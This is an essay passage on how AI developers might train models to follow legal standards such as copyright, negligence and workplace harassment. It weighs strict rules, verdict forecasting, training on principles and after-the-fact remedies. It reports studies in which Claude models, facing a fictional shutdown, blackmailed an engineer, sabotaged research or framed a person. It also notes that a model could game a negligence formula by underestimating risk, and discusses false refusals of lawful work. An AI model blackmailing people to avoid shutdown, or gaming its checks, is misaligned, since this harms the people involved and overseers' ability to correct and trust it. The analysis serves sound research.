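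Anthropic faced a different but relevant problem when some of its models, under a fictional threat of being shut down, blackmailed the engineer responsible. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on dilemmas very similar to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had none of it, though other differences between the models could also have contributed.

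This evidence is too weak to support the argument. Training left bad behaviour in place in cases the test didn't cover, but there is no sign that it moved bad behaviour into those cases. Training also made the test less useful for finding the remaining problems.

There is also evidence that optimising a proxy can improve the behaviour it stands for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that improved scores on public benchmarks for ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for and in audits with longer conversations.

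Two features of that study limit what it implies for legal standards. First, each attempt trained the model for only about 30 minutes on one chip, which put little pressure on the model, although the agents could try many methods. Second, the study used problems that already had objective benchmarks. It contrasts these with tasks where flawed human judgment could let mistakes through unnoticed, and deciding whether a retold plot infringes fits that description.

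The claim about optimisation is therefore true only under some conditions. It is most convincing when a developer trains hard against a judge with a consistent blind spot, and least convincing when the developer makes small changes and checks them with tests not used in training. A developer can respond to the remaining errors in at least four ways, each with a different trade-off.

### A strict rule as a safe margin

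A developer can replace the standard with a rule strict enough to exclude the contested cases. A wizard-story service might refuse any output with three named characters from a listed novel, whatever the user's purpose. Anyone can check whether an output breaks such a rule, and users can predict its effects. But the rule also blocks lawful work, especially parody and criticism, which have to resemble their subject. It also protects only against the kinds of copying its author thought of, so a retelling with new names would pass.

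OpenAI limits this approach in its Model Spec. Hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, mostly prohibit serious harms. The company says it adds rules that could restrict intellectual freedom only when it considers them necessary. Most other guidance consists of defaults that people can change.

One of its hard rules is that models must not break the law. That rule includes every standard in the law, such as substantial similarity and reasonable care, so a model can't follow it without making the judgments that a hard rule is supposed to avoid.

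The same issue affects proposals for law-following AI. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that governments should require some AI agents in high-stakes settings to refuse illegal actions, even when their users order them. They emphasise core parts of constitutional and criminal law, which is a sensible place to start because an agent doesn't need a close reading of precedent to recognise that draining a stranger's bank account is theft. The proposal is harder to apply in areas of law where a lawful act and an unlawful one can look the same to the agent.

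### Predicting the decider

Following Holmes, a developer can train a program to forecast what a court or jury would do, and act on the forecast. This keeps more lawful outputs than a strict rule because it can take context into account. But it includes no independent standard for what the law should require, so it repeats whatever mistakes judges and juries make.

Widespread use of forecasts could also stop the law from developing. Suppose every large developer refuses stories with more than a 30% chance of infringing. Courts would then see fewer disputes about borderline stories, which are the disputes that would show where the line falls. The programs would go on relying on old cases, and writers would lose the chance to win a ruling that such stories are lawful.

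A forecast is also a poor explanation. A novelist who learns that 70% of jurors would object to her draft still doesn't know which scene to change, but she could usually learn that from a judge's opinion.

### Training on principles and reasons

A developer can teach a model why some answers are better than others, rather than give it verdicts to imitate, and hope that it applies those reasons to new cases. The best recent evidence for this approach comes from the work on blackmail.

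Kutasov and colleagues started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on new examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with the same number of examples in each set and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

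In a very different dataset, a user faced a dilemma, such as how to arbitrate a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and the AI gave advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved the model as much as roughly 85 million tokens of the close imitations, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. The quality of the reasoning was crucial, since the rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the values and character the company wants Claude to have.

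Training models on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

For copyright, this suggests that developers should train models on judges' reasons, such as those in Judge Miller's *Top Gun* opinion, as well as verdicts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give another reason to expect explanations to matter. They trained models on documents discussing a set of principles, then on examples of the desired behaviour. Models trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents discussed. Verdicts alone would probably leave it just as unclear which principles a model would learn.

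But all of these results come from tests with clear right answers. Almost everyone agrees, for example, that an AI shouldn't blackmail an engineer. The experiments show that a model can apply principles in unfamiliar situations, but they don't show that it can apply them correctly where informed people disagree. Someone who has learned why copyright protects expression may still not know whether a 580-word summary of *A Game of Thrones* takes too much.

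Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods don't replace good rewards, and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Anthropic's view has since become more guarded. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because teaching reasons can work better than teaching verdicts and still fail fairly often.

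### Written principles need interpretation

OpenAI moved further towards principles in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't reach. The revision organises the guidance around five values, including care, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes following relevant social and professional norms. The company dropped most of its detailed guidance on style but kept firm boundaries and a ranking of whose instructions come first. It also said its models don't yet fully reflect the document.

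"Relevant professional norms" is a standard, and someone has to decide which norms are relevant. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had explained that it didn't rely on values alone because a good value like "be honest" doesn't settle what a model should do when honesty conflicts with kindness. The company compared its approach to a constitution that needs later rulings to settle unforeseen cases. Claude's constitution can be compared to a legal one too, and Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws* how far ideas from constitutional law, such as fidelity to the text, apply to it.

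Worked examples can partly replace past rulings, but only if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. The criticism applies equally to copyright, where examples of a copied page and of a story that shares only a premise teach a model very little about how to judge a close retelling.

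He, Nadeem and colleagues measured this kind of ambiguity in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They had a panel of models apply written principles to 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, and looked for disagreement. Rewriting the ambiguous principles made the verdicts more consistent, and so did telling the models how to interpret them, much as legal canons guide judges. Consistency helps people predict what a system will do, but the models could all agree on a bad interpretation.

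A developer who trains a model on principles mainly gives up the ability to check the result, because nobody can inspect a model's grasp of a principle the way they can inspect a 50-token limit. The approach also gives the model some of the authority that used to belong to judges or users. Mowshowitz quotes a passage of the Spec warning that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in situations people didn't anticipate, while one that decides for itself what people "really" want replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI's compromise is for the model to raise overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the person. This works when the person asking will bear the consequences, but less well when they fall on someone else, as when a user wants to copy another person's novel.

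### Correcting mistakes afterwards

The law lets people act without being able to predict every verdict. Courts then hear complaints and make the loser pay. A developer can copy parts of this arrangement, accepting that some wrong outputs will get through and some lawful ones will be blocked.

Appeals deal with wrongful refusals. Under Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, large platforms that host users' uploads must offer a complaints procedure when they block something, and a person must review the decision. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice said that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The directive covers uploads, not generated text, but a chatbot's developer could offer a similar appeal. Each successful appeal would give the developer a contested case with a reason attached,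 though users with the most time and confidence would probably file most of them.

A licence avoids the question of similarity. If the novelist agrees to retellings for a fee, nobody has to decide whether output B, which keeps her plot in new words, infringes. But developers may pay for uses that the law already allows, and only owners with something valuable to sell will get much attention.

An indemnity shifts the cost of an error from the customer to the vendor. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products and to pay any resulting judgments, provided they had left its filters on. This makes sense because Microsoft can spread the risk over many customers and is better placed to improve the filters. But an indemnity doesn't help someone whose lawful request the filter refused.

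All three methods depend on mistakes being visible and repairable. With copyright, a publisher can recognise its own novel and put a price on the loss. Developers who want to apply the same methods to other norms can't assume that a mistake will be noticed or that it can be repaired.

### What copyright has that other norms lack

Copyright is an unusually convenient standard to study because each output can be compared with a reference work, courts have decided many cases, and money can usually compensate the owner. Comparing it with two other standards in US law, negligence and harassment, shows how much depends on these features. Negligence is injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. Harassment has several legal definitions, and this comparison uses the one for hostile workplaces.

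| | Copyright | Negligence | Workplace harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of comparison | An existing work | What a reasonably careful person would have done | What a reasonable person in the victim's position would find abusive |
| What a court examines | Two works and how the later one came about | An act or omission and the injury it caused | Everything that happened, often over months |
| Effect of permission | A licence makes copying lawful | A waiver sometimes prevents a claim | Welcome conduct isn't harassment |
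| Can money repair the harm? | Usually | Often not, if someone dies or suffers permanent injury | Only in part |

### Negligence

Negligence seems easier to compute than similarity because Judge Learned Hand, who said that nobody could fix the boundary between idea and expression, gave it a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, he reasoned that failing to take a precaution is careless if

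B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about painkillers. Asking each user about kidney disease first takes a few seconds of their time, worth two cents. Without the question, one conversation in ten million leads to an injury costing $500,000, so P × L is five cents. The chatbot should ask, because five cents is more than the two cents of the user's time.

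The formula's arithmetic is simple, but people still have to supply the inputs. Someone has to think of asking about kidney disease, estimate a very small probability and put a price on an injury. There is no reference work to compare the advice with, because the careful person is hypothetical. The clean-room protection described earlier has no equivalent either, because advice can be careless wherever it came from. Jurors usually hear about a reasonable person and not about the formula, so even a correct calculation might not predict their verdict.

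A developer also cannot rely on doing what its competitors do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

The four-step argument applies to negligence at least as strongly as to copyright. The program can't observe most of the user's medical history, and a jury decides what was reasonable only after someone is hurt. If a developer rewards a model for passing the formula and lets the model estimate P, the model can pass by underestimating it. To prevent this, the estimates should come from injury records or from people the model can't influence.

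Negligence claims are very common, but most concern car crashes, falls and treatment by human professionals, so past cases are of limited help. Success in court is also a misleading training label, because a claim normally requires an injury. If two users receive the same dangerous advice and only one follows it and is hurt, only that user can sue, even though the advice was equally careless in both cases. A developer should therefore train on whether the advice was careful rather than on who won the case.

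Strict rules are useful as a minimum. In many states, breaking a safety law without an excuse counts as negligence, though obeying it doesn't prove that someone was careful. Correcting mistakes afterwards works less well for physical injuries than for copyright infringement. Insurance can pay for an operation, but it can't undo a fatal overdose. When the possible injury is severe, a developer therefore has more reason to accept false refusals or to send the user to a pharmacist.

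### Harassment

In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a workplace is unlawfully hostile if the victim found it hostile or abusive and a reasonable person would too. Courts consider how often the conduct happened, how severe it was, whether it was threatening or humiliating, and whether it interfered with the victim's work. No single factor is essential, and courts have no formula for combining them.

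Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a teasing message to a colleague every morning. A filter that reads one message at a time may correctly approve each one, yet by the sixtieth the colleague could have a good harassment claim. To catch this, the filter would need to consider the whole series and anything the user said in the office, which it can't observe. Copyright has a milder version of this problem when an output takes something from several pictures by one illustrator, because the pictures are available for comparison.

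A list of forbidden words doesn't help much in identifying abuse. It misses polite messages that humiliate someone, and it can block a victim who wants help writing a complaint that quotes the abuse. A false refusal can therefore do more harm than in copyright, where a user loses a story, because it can deny help to the person the rule is meant to protect.

The same conduct can be acceptable in one context and abusive in another. In *Oncale v. Sundowner* (1998), the Supreme Court observed that a coach who smacks a football player on the buttocks as he runs onto the field doesn't create an abusive environment, but that the same behaviour towards the coach's secretary could. A person who knows both settings recognises the difference immediately, and a trained model might too. Principles and reasons are therefore probably more useful here than a similarity score, though the experiments on blackmail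 didn't test cases like this.

Permission also works differently. For example, OpenAI says the model should generally go along with a user who asks it to "roast" them, despite its default against abuse. But the user can give permission only for themselves, not for a colleague. A colleague who enjoys the first few jokes can stop enjoying them without telling anyone, while a copyright licence is usually in writing and includes terms for when it ends.

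Predicted verdicts are a poor guide to good behaviour when the law prohibits only severe or pervasive conduct, as US workplace harassment law does. A forecaster might correctly report that one cruel message would almost certainly not lead to liability, but most employers, and probably most developers, would still not want an assistant to write it. They would have to decide how much stricter than the law to be, and they could not use court decisions to check that choice.

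An appeals procedure may not help the person who needs it. The colleague, for example, may never learn that a model wrote the messages. By contrast, a publisher that finds its novel in a chatbot's answers knows whom to contact, and Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers gives them a formal way to complain.
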